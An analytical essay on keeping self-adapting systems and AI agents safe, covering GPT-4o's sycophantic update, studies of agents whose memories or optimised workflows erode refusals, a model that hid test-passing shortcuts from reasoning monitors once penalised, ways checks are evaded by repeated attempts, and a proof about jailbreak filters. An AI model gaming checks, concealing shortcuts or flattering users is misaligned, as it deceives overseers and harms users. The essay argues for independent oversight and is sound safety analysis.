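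The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of questions, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. That impression was OpenAI's only reason to hold the update back, and it went ahead because users had responded well. It later described this as the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

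The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them. The testers' impression did not depend on those ratings, and OpenAI later concluded that it had indicated a problem the other tests missed.

This case comes from real use, but it is limited evidence. OpenAI's engineers trained and released the update, so GPT-4o was not adapting itself. A general chatbot is also not safety-critical in the way a flight controller is, though OpenAI acknowledged risks to mental health and noted that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

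An AI agent that learns from its own successes can follow a proxy with no engineer involved. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, write the usual rule for updating such an agent's memory M as

M_{t+1} = M_t ∪ {(q_t, s_t) : r_t > δ}

Here q_t is a task, s_t the agent's strategy, r_t its success score and δ the pass mark. The rule sets a minimum for success but none for safety, privacy or honesty, so a strategy that succeeds through a dubious shortcut enters the memory as easily as a sound one. The team gave agents harmless problems in mathematics, science, coding and tool use, and told them accurately whether each answer was right. As the agents gained experience, their task performance generally rose and their trustworthiness on separate tests declined, by amounts that varied between subjects.

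Cheng and colleagues propose a remedy in which a second component judges each memory and attaches a warning about its risks. They report that this reduces the decline. However, the agent still ranks relevant memories by how much they have contributed to past successes, so a risky strategy that keeps working stays near the top despite its warning.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a similar effect in an agent's workflow, the sequence of steps in which it calls its language model. They used an optimiser called AFlow to revise a workflow over 20 rounds and kept the version that scored best on ordinary programming problems. Then they asked the agent for harmful code. The agent had refused 36.3 per cent of these requests with the original workflow, and it refused 5.6 per cent with the optimised one. The share for which it produced harmful code rose from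 54.4 to 83.1 per cent.

The optimised workflow generated three answers and combined them into one, which looked innocuous. But the combining step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request could be more dangerous. In one case it rejected a harmless simulation and selected code that actually communicated with an attacker's server. The same pressure acts on any program that selects its next version by score, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code.

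### Forgetting safe behaviour

A neural network stores many behaviours in the same weights, so training on one task can damage its performance on another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Gong and colleagues point out that forgetting a capability does not necessarily make a system less safe. For example, a coding agent that forgets an obsolete programming language is less capable but probably no more dangerous. If it instead stops asking permission before deleting files, it becomes less safe even though it still writes excellent code. The two losses can coincide in a machine such as an aircraft, where a controller that forgets how to land in a crosswind is both less capable and less safe.

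Gong and colleagues therefore propose measuring each safety property separately, before and after an update:

Δr = r(S_{t+1}; J\*, E\*) − r(S_t; J\*, E\*)

Here r is the measured risk of one kind of failure, S_t and S_{t+1} are the system before and after the update, and J\* and E\* are an evaluator and a test environment that stay the same for both measurements. A positive result means the measured risk has risen, but it does not prove that the update caused the rise. Keeping the evaluator the same matters because a benchmark can record every update and still miss drift if the criterion for selecting updates has changed, as *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) observes.

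An average score can hide this kind of loss. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, including 5 that it should refuse. At first it refuses all 5 and succeeds at 80 per cent of the rest. After further training it succeeds at 85 per cent of the rest but refuses none of the 5. Its overall score rises from 80.01 to 84.96 per cent. The mechanism resembles bursting in adaptive controllers, where parameters wander because steady operation carries little information about them, just as ordinary tasks carry little information about when to refuse.

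Shao and colleagues tested this with SEAgent, an agent that learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks built around its recent failures. Before practising, it refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites. They also tracked models trained by a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. They tested the models' safety every ten steps over 200 training steps, and the share of safe responses drifted downwards. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

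Forgotten safety training could explain these findings, but practice at completing tasks may also have made the models more likely to comply with any request. Some of the Absolute Zero models were also built on base models, which have had little safety training to forget.

### Shortcuts stored without their conditions

If an agent's weights stay fixed and only its memory grows, any unsafe behaviour it develops comes from the added memory. Its original safe behaviour is still in the weights, so deleting the memory should restore it. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested this by removing a memory that represented the result of earlier adaptation, and the rate of unsafe responses fell substantially.

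According to Gong and colleagues, an agent's memory can become dangerous without any attacker if the agent summarises a successful strategy and leaves out the conditions that made it safe. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store well-rated episodes and later look them up by similarity of meaning. Such retrieval makes the problem worse because a new case can closely resemble an old one and still differ in the one fact that made the old action safe.

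In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, a medical agent had a memory of past cases in which reassurance had worked well. When a user reported having been shot, the agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. The test was one of 40 written cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60 per cent of cases when they had such memories, and in none without them. Telling the models to treat memories only as reference reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, so the results show how readily models follow a misleading memory, but not how often one would arise in use.

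They also ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated conversations in which it built up its own memory. Its behaviour was stable until about the sixtieth conversation, when the agent suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. The rating was itself a proxy, so two mechanisms contributed to the change. Unlike the Absolute Zero models, which declined slowly, this agent would have passed a safety test shortly before the refund.

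A system can also reuse a tool outside the conditions it was built for. One agent wrote a program to strip names, phone numbers and similar details from customer data, and later ran it on medical records. The program left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

The largest drop in refusals that Shao and colleagues reported for memory came from a coding agent that had stored strategies from three rounds of fixing software bugs. It refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code without these strategies and 54.4 per cent with them. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. A sceptic could attribute these changes to prompt length, since the stored strategies make the prompt longer and long prompts can themselves degrade a model's behaviour.

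Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. They let agents built on seven language models gather experience from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. All seven agents carried out more harmful requests than before on each of three benchmarks, with increases of roughly 2 to 14 percentage points. For five of the models, the team also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out.

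| Model | Before | With stored experience | With an equally long prompt and no experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone made little difference, so the content of the memories must account for most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues then read the cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent repeated an action that had been harmless before but was now dangerous, such as lighting a flame in a household. In others, it had learned a general routine for completing tasks, which made it more inclined to act than to refuse. This second fault is broader than a missing condition, because no single memory was wrong in any situation. Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though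 each memory was harmless.

In the remaining cases, which made up 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases depending on the model, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task only because its output was in the wrong format, and the memory corrected the format. Some of the measured decline in safety was therefore a gain in capability rather than a loss of caution.

All these agents worked in laboratory settings, such as benchmark websites, simulated households and written scenarios, and other language models did much of the judging. None of the agents controlled dangerous equipment or treated patients. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models. Within these tests, the decline continued in runs of more than 800 steps and showed no sign of reversing on its own.

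Zhao and colleagues also let agents store their refusals of harmful tasks alongside their successes. This reduced the harm, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests too. In a safety-critical system, a wrong refusal can also injure someone, for example if a medical agent withholds an urgent warning.

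## Why the check must come from outside the system

Five premises support the case against relying on a system's own assessment of whether each change is safe to keep, though such an assessment is an obvious remedy for these faults. Some of the premises hold for any self-adapting safety-critical system, while others depend on how its designers built it.

### The argument, premise by premise

Currently, at least in aviation, people approve a safety-critical system based on behaviour that they specified, predicted and verified beforehand. This could change, and a regulator might instead approve a procedure for changing the system, as with the water heater that tests each new neural network in simulation. Somebody would still have to specify and verify that procedure.

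Adaptation by definition changes the approved behaviour, but the amount of change depends on the system. A heater that only chooses among ten approved settings does only what its engineers have examined, so this argument for an outside check does not apply to it.

A self-adapting system changes in ways that improve whatever its evaluator measures, which is rarely the whole of safety. The underwater vehicle's cost formula rewards speed, so the vehicle tends to go faster as long as its readings stay accurate and its energy use stays low. If divers are working nearby, going faster improves the vehicle's score but puts them in more danger. The designers can add a term for divers, but then they have to think of fishing lines and seals as well. Whether the evaluator omits part of safety depends on the system. A heater with a single hazard might have a complete evaluator, but nobody knows how to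 write one for an airliner or a hospital.

A system's assessment of a change usually shares the data and errors that produced the change. Suppose a water heater with a 90 °C limit has a thermometer that reads 10 degrees low. If the heater retunes itself until the water is at 95 °C, the thermometer reads 85 °C and the heater passes its own test. Repeating the test doesn't help, because averaging n readings shrinks the random noise by a factor of √n but leaves the fixed error unchanged. Engineers can give the self-test its own thermometer, but the more of the self-test they separate in this way, the closer it comes to being an external check, even if it is housed in the same unit.

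Finally, some failures are irreversible, so a system cannot always try a change, detect the harm and go back. Restoring a hospital's earlier model does not bring back patients who died under the new one, and when a single aircraft is lost, there are no other versions of it to carry on. Some failures, like the X-15's, also happen too quickly to reverse. Every safety-critical system can, by definition, fail irreversibly, but systems differ in how easily adaptation can lead to such a failure.

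If all five premises hold, a system's favourable assessment of its own change is not enough reason to keep the change. Self-assessment can still be useful because it is quick, can use internal values that an outsider can't measure, and catches many crude faults, such as a new network that outputs nothing. Failing a self-test is a good reason to reject a change.

### Four kinds of independence

A check can run on the same circuit board as the adapting system and still be external, and a check that another company runs can fail to be. An external check is one whose data, criterion and authority the adapting system cannot alter. It also needs its own implementation, because two components can make the same mistake without either of them altering the other. That gives four kinds of independence:

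- **Data or sensors.** The check uses evidence that the adapting system does not produce, select or edit. The system can affect a reading only by changing the thing that the sensor measures, as a heater does when it heats the water.
- **Criterion.** Someone else sets the standard for passing and derives it from the safety requirements, without borrowing the system's evaluator. Adaptation cannot move it.
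- **Implementation.** The check works by a different method, preferably with different code and hardware, so that one fault is unlikely to disable both.
- **Authority.** The check, or a person acting on it, can stop or reverse a change without the adapting system's cooperation, and the system cannot switch it off.

The table applies this definition to four candidates. "Possible" means that designers could provide that kind of independence, though nothing about the candidate guarantees it.

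| Candidate | Data | Criterion | Implementation | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second copy of the same model | Possible | No | No | Possible |
| Monitor trained on the same data | No | Possible | Partly | Possible |
| Human who sees only the system's summary | No | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Separate thermometer and cut-off valve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A second copy of the same model has whatever fault led the first copy to propose a dangerous change. If the model's answers involve some randomness, the copy may catch an occasional slip, but it will tend to repeat a systematic error. A check's overall accuracy therefore tells engineers little. They need to know how it performs on the changes that the system has already got wrong:

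P(dangerous change accepted) = P(system proposes it) × P(check misses it, given that the system proposed it)

Suppose one update in 1,000 is dangerous, and in general tests the check misses one dangerous update in 100. If the check's errors are unrelated to the system's, one update in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. But if the check shares the fault behind these dangerous updates and misses nine in ten of them, about one update in 1,100 is dangerous and gets through, which is only slightly better than the one in 1,000 with no check.

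Even programs written by different people tend to fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than chance would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent level. A second copy of a neural network is even less independent, because it doesn't come from a different author.

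A monitor trained on the same data as the system may not repeat all of its errors, because its design and task can differ, but it is likely to miss whatever the data lack. If the hospital's model can no longer recognize a rare poisoning because recent records contain no case of it, a monitor trained on those records is unlikely to detect the gap.

A human overseer can judge separately from the system and may apply different standards, but is not fully independent if the system determines what the overseer sees. A hospital manager who sees only that 92 per cent of alerts were accepted cannot tell whether patients without alerts are getting worse. The manager may have full legal authority to switch the model off but never see grounds to do so. Giving the manager a random sample of patients' records, selected by someone other than the model, would restore much of that independence.

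The thermometer and valve are independent in all four ways, but they cover only one hazard. They would not stop a heater that had learned to save energy by keeping its tank lukewarm, which lets dangerous bacteria grow. A safety-critical system may need many such checks, and for some hazards nobody knows how to design one.

### Why testing cannot keep pace

Engineers might try to avoid the whole question by testing the adapted system for long enough. The difficulty is how long that would take. The most commonly quoted target for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work out that this means about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, the target isn't extravagant.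 (The official requirement excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when everything else has a number.)

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of T hours without one is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁹, testers need a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would complete it only 5 per cent of the time:

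e^(−10⁻⁹T) = 0.05, so T = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years for one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years without a failure. Butler and Finelli consider a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

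Removing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough, because the frequent ones appear first and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

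Results from simulation would apply only to the simulated world. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight a thousand times faster than real time, could get through three billion hours in under two weeks. But Littlewood and Strigini require the test cases behind any such prediction to be statistically representative of real use. If the simulator leaves out icing, none of the three billion hours will test how the system handles it. Testers also need some way to decide whether each of the system's outputs was correct.

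All of this concerns software that stays the same during the test. An update puts the earlier evidence in doubt, even when it is meant to remove a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix could reduce reliability by an "unbounded" amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. Butler and Finelli add that if the failure rate varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each moment of interest.

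Suppose the 1,000 aircraft fly 10 hours a day and install a shared update every night. Each version accumulates 10,000 hours before the next one replaces it. If no aircraft fails in that time, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 hours, which is 300,000 times the target. If each aircraft learns separately, each version gets only 10 hours, and testers can be equally confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10 hours. Evidence from earlier versions remains valid if somebody can show that the update changed nothing important, but testing alone cannot show that.

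Thirty years later, the limit on what testing can show still applies. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can establish an upper bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but finds that bound too high in practice for systems such as avionics. In the 2025 talk *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini said that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents are very improbable are "so often wrong".

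Testing is more useful when the reliability target is modest. Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, which 100 machines can complete in two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a moderately dependable surgical robot might still reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons fail fairly often too. Even then, a robot that changes every night would need some assurance besides testing.

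Testers can also accumulate evidence about a check, provided the check doesn't change. If it acts only on demand, as an emergency shutdown system does, about 3,000 correct responses in a row give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the adapting system needs the check no more than once in a million hours, the two together should meet the one-in-a-billion target, but this assumes that adaptation never makes the demands more frequent and that the system and the check fail independently.

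Testing can't establish that independence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, separate versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail together once in 10 million hours. That is about a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not show them failing together. Designers therefore need a physical or logical reason to expect independence, such as a separate sensor with its own power supply.

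### When training works against the check

A check that is sound at first can lose its value when the system's changes depend on passing it. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble, such as a plan to make a program pass its tests without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026), Google's account of the model's safety, describes a training run where a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

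Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent. Anyone watching only that number would have thought the model had improved greatly. But features of the model's solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the 26 per cent rise is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

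In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. But the evidence comes from one small run that produced no released model, and Google's engineers did the training. It shows that optimisation can undermine a check, but gives little idea of how large or fast the effect would be in a system that adapts during use.

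Written reasoning was always a weak check by the definition above, because the model being checked produces it. It can still be informative if training gives the model no incentive to write one thing rather than another, but the accidental penalty created such an incentive.

A check with its own data can also become less reliable if the system gets many attempts at it. Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of unsafe changes, and the system keeps proposing variants of an unsafe change because they score well on its evaluator. If the test's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 variants gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. Any test that decides which changes to keep has this weakness to some degree. Engineers can limit the number of attempts, return only a pass or fail, and keep some measurements out of the selection so that they can check the passes against them. The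 heater's cut-off is harder to get past through repeated attempts, because the usual way to keep the reading low on a thermometer in the outflow is to keep the outflow cool.

### Freezing, delay and misplaced trust

One objection to external checks is that they will block needed changes. A frozen system is also dangerous when something breaks or when the world changes, as sepsis models were during the pandemic. Wilkinson and colleagues list detecting performance loss from failure or damage among the benefits of adaptive flight control. If an aircraft has lost most of its tail, a check that holds the controller to its old settings may cause a crash.

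An external check could block a change that would have saved the aircraft, but this danger is an argument against badly chosen limits more than against external checks. Let p be the probability that a change saves an aircraft that would otherwise crash, and q the probability that it destroys one that would otherwise survive. The check should allow the change when p is greater than q. On an intact aircraft p is close to zero, so even a small q is a reason to refuse. After severe damage p may be large, and the check should permit much riskier changes. However, something other than the adaptive controller must confirm the damage, because otherwise a faulty sensor could mislead the controller and loosen the limits at the same time.

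Outside checkers may also be slower and have less information. A flight controller typically takes ten or more inputs a second, and no committee can review its changes at that speed. But people can set a limit in advance, and a simple device can enforce it within milliseconds. The device needs much less information than the controller because its task is easier. For example, a device needs only one thermometer to recognise that a water heater's outflow is close to 90 °C, but the heater's controller needs much more information to heat the water efficiently.

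This reply is weaker where danger has no simple sign. The real test of a cancer-screening model may be whether patients are alive five years later, and an AI agent's harmful edit to a program can look like ordinary work. In such cases, an external check has to be slow or unreliable. A hospital can delay changes or try them on a few patients first, but other patients may then have to wait for a real improvement. For such systems the objection is partly correct, and the difficulty of checking is a reason to ask whether they need to adapt during use at all.

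Human supervisors also tend to over-trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. This would defeat the purpose of a human check, since a doctor who accepts every recommendation catches no errors. OpenAI made a related mistake with the sycophantic GPT-4o when it gave users' approval more weight than its expert testers' doubts.

Workload makes over-trust more likely. A reviewer who has to approve 500 updates in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. If that reviewer approves 499 of them, the record could equally mean that the system is very safe or that the reviewer isn't paying attention. An employer can tell the difference by slipping in updates known to be faulty and counting how many the reviewer rejects. Supervisors also do better when they have evidence the system didn't prepare, and when changes are blocked unless they approve them. Even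 with these measures, people aren't reliable enough to be the only check on a fast and dangerous system.

### Checking the checker

If a system needs a checker, the checker seems to need one too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) formalises this worry. It builds partly on Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The paper argues that the same obstacle applies to the property "stays safe while modifying itself", and that it recurs at every level if a more capable supervisor verifies the system and a still more capable one verifies the supervisor.

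The conclusion is sound for a series of ever more powerful programs, but engineers don't have to build one. Rice's theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for all programs, but engineers can still prove that particular programs are safe, or refuse to use programs for which they have no proof. The series of checkers can end at a component that does not adapt and is small enough for people to examine every case, such as a valve that closes at 90 °C. People still have to test the valve's thermometer from time to time. Such a small component can also check only simple properties, so it cannot judge whether a piece of text is dangerous.

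### What the NIST proof establishes

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) considers an AI system that takes text prompts and has a fixed policy for blocking unacceptable ones. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. Vassilev proves that for any fixed checker there is a true statement T about the blocked prompts for which no p makes C(T, p) equal 1. NIST, the US standards agency, announced the proof on 9 June 2026 as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

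The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a prompt x, let T be the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, T is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

Suppose the checker could confirm T for one of these prompts. Someone could then write a program that goes through all pairs of blocked prompts and proofs in order of length, stops at the first pair the checker accepts, and outputs the prompt. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If n is a million, it takes 20 bits, so if the rest takes 50,000, the whole program has 50,020 bits. But the checker has confirmed that no program of a million bits or fewer can output that prompt. This is a contradiction,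 so the checker can never confirm T.

The unconfirmable truth concerns the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt x, not whether x is harmful, and the policy in the proof already blocks x. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that, for any policy, some harmful prompt will evade it, although Vassilev infers this and NIST's announcement presents it as the result. A policy that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it but no harmful prompt can evade it.

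Such a policy would be useless, but there are other reasons to believe the inference for useful policies. Vassilev points out that language is ambiguous, so a request to explain how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. Attackers also hide requests in role-play, in poetry and in pictures made of keyboard characters, and Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. This is strong empirical evidence that fixed text filters fail in practice, but it is not a proof that they must fail.

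Vassilev applies the theorem to any AI system that takes prompts as strings, whatever its architecture, and gives a second version for prompts of limited length. The second version is non-trivial only when prompts can be much longer than the search program, as they can with current models. Neither version shows that a fixed temperature limit or a fixed range of gains must fail, because a safeguard such as a cut-off valve can work without anyone confirming anything about the lengths of programs. The proof also does not deal specifically with systems that change themselves.

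NIST's advice to monitor continuously is not part of the theorem. The agency recommends that developers keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Each updated checker is still a fixed checker, so the theorem applies to it too and the updating never ends. Vassilev aims to make a successful attack require more resources than attackers have.

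If an AI agent adapts and its guardrails are updated too, the check changes along with the system it is checking. If the agent writes or selects those updates, the check is no longer independent. If people write them, each new version still needs testing, because tests of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Restricting what the agent is able to do limits the damage and relies less on recognising dangerous text. For example, an agent that has no means of altering an infusion pump's software cannot alter it, whatever prompt it receives and whatever it has learned.

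## Why self-adaptation is not natural selection

Living things have adapted to ice ages, new predators and antibiotics without anyone checking the changes beforehand. Much of this adaptation came from natural selection, which works on populations and depends on many variants failing. A single aircraft that retunes itself cannot adapt in that way, so the adaptation of living things does not show that a machine could adapt safely on its own.

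### What natural selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the idea:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differences in reproduction).
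3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more (heredity).

A population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. The mechanism of inheritance doesn't matter, and individuals don't have to compete for scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more nutrients than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

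Lewontin describes experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which selection acted on RNA molecules that an enzyme was copying. When the mixture contained a chemical that inhibits copying, ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow about 42,000-fold in an hour. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

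Selection is the spread of some variants in a population because they survive, reproduce or are copied more than others. In a mixture of molecules that are being copied, for example, mutants can become a larger share without any molecule having to change. Self-adaptation is a change within one individual. A flight controller that raises its gain is still the same controller, and it leaves no offspring.

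| | Natural selection | Self-adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of variants in a population | One system's parameters, structure or stored knowledge |
| What judges the change | Actual survival and reproduction | An evaluator, usually one that people wrote |
| Who bears the failures | Mostly the variants that fail | The system and the people who depend on it |
| Are failures independent? | Often in part, because variants differ | No, because there is only one system |
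| What is preserved | Whatever reproduces | Whatever scores well |

Natural selection has one advantage here because it acts on actual outcomes rather than measurements of them. A bacterium that cannot resist an antibiotic dies, even if a faulty measurement shows that it survived. The water heater with the faulty thermometer, by contrast, passed its own test while overheating. But this accuracy depends on individuals dying, so natural selection helps only where there are individuals to spare.

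### A thousand lineages and one aircraft

Suppose a thousand lineages of bacteria are each growing in their own dish. An antibiotic added to every dish kills all but one lineage, which has a mutation that makes it resistant. If one resistant cell survives and divides every half hour, it has about a thousand descendants five hours later. The bacteria have adapted, even though 99.9 per cent of the lineages died out.

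A large population can rely on changes that would be reckless for an individual. If each lineage has an independent 1 per cent chance of carrying a mutation that saves it, the chance that at least one of the thousand survives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 99.996 per cent

An aircraft that relied on a change with the same odds would have a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Most changes to a flight controller are much less risky, but a self-adapting aircraft makes many of them and has to survive them all. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying the aircraft, its chance of surviving 1,000 changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

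In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems should develop safety as an immune system does, through continual exposure to threats. But they note that biological systems can tolerate individual failures, while advanced AI systems must avoid irreversible catastrophic ones. They therefore propose to keep improving one persistent system within a verified safety margin, rather than producing many systems and discarding the unsafe ones.

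The immune system uses selection inside one individual. According to the clonal selection theory that Lewontin describes, the body holds many types of cells, each making a different antibody, and an infection makes the matching type multiply. The body can adapt this way because it can survive losing cells. An engineer can imitate this by having a machine try out many variants somewhere harmless, such as a simulation.

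Selection inside a body can also kill the body. Lewontin counts tumour growth as natural selection among cells, since tumour cells reproduce rapidly and crowd out normal ones. He also describes a mutant particle in the mould *Aspergillus* that displaces the normal version within a cell, although a mould that carries only the mutant dies. Those deaths stop the mutant from taking over the whole population.

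Selection can therefore preserve traits that are unsafe for the organism that carries them or for others. The resistant bacteria in the dishes are better adapted than their ancestors and more dangerous to a patient.

### A machine that searches for stability

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that seems to blur the distinction between self-adaptation and natural selection. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) compared learning with natural selection. Dead organisms cannot breed, so successful variants tend to replace unsuccessful ones. He argued that unstable patterns of behaviour likewise tend to destroy themselves, so stable patterns tend to replace them.

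Ashby's machine, the homeostat, had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position determined a current that pushed on the other three, and adjustable settings determined the direction and strength of each push. With some settings, the magnets settled in the centre and returned there if someone moved them. With others, they swung away faster and faster. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch stepped to another setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Four switches with 25 positions each gave 390,625 combinations. The switches kept stepping until the magnets settled. In one trial, Ashby reversed a connection, and the machine went through three unstable settings before the fourth worked.

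Ashby imagined the homeostat flying an aircraft whose ailerons, the surfaces that control roll, were connected in reverse. An ordinary autopilot would increase a small roll until the aircraft crashed. The homeostat would do the same only until the roll became large enough to trigger a new setting. Ashby concluded that such a pilot "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random".

This is safe only if the aircraft survives the search. Ashby later specified, in a definition quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, that the settings change "when and only when" certain variables pass given limits. The machine therefore rejects a setting only after one of those variables has passed its limit. If a fraction s of the settings are stable and the machine picks at random, it will try an average of (1 − s)/s unstable settings before it finds a stable one. That is 3 if a quarter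 of the settings are stable, and 99 if one in a hundred is. A population could spread 99 failures over 99 individuals, but the homeostat has to go through all of them itself. An aircraft could do this only if the limits were well inside what the airframe can withstand and each failed attempt were short.

The homeostat has no population, reproduction or heredity, so it doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions. It avoids the slow drift of the adaptive controllers described earlier, because it changes its settings only when something goes outside its limits. But the settings it finds may work only in the conditions in which it found them. When Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, the machine found stable settings, but it became unstable once he removed the fibre.

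### Simulated populations and identical fleets

A genetic algorithm does meet Lewontin's conditions. It starts with many candidate designs, scores them, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. Suppose engineers use one to design a landing controller, with 500 candidates in each of 200 generations. Most of the 100,000 candidates may crash, but only in a simulator. The engineers then verify the best candidate, freeze it and install it in an aircraft.

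This is selection as a design method, and the controller that flies is a frozen system. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about AI in *The Selfish Machine?*. Developers may use genetic algorithms in a contained environment, but people still decide which of the resulting programs to launch, modify or abandon. The engineers' final verification is essential because the algorithm selects for a high score in the simulator and can't select against hazards that the simulator omits. If the aircraft ran the algorithm in flight and installed each winner itself, it would be a self-adapting system, like the water heater that tests new neural networks in simulation.

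A fleet of vehicles can behave like a single individual even though it looks like a population. Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 self-driving cars, and each new version of their software has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that disables the brakes in a hard frost. If each car learned separately and the faults were independent, about ten cars would fail in the first hard frost, which would warn the manufacturer and leave about 990 cars working. If all the cars receive the same update, there is a 99 per cent chance that none will fail and a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will fail on the same morning.

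The average number of failures is ten in both cases, but the shared update puts the whole fleet at risk at once. Releasing the update to a few cars first would restore some of the protection. Even if failures were fully independent, the comparison with bacteria would fail because people would be riding in the ten cars that failed.

### How fast selection, learning and search adapt

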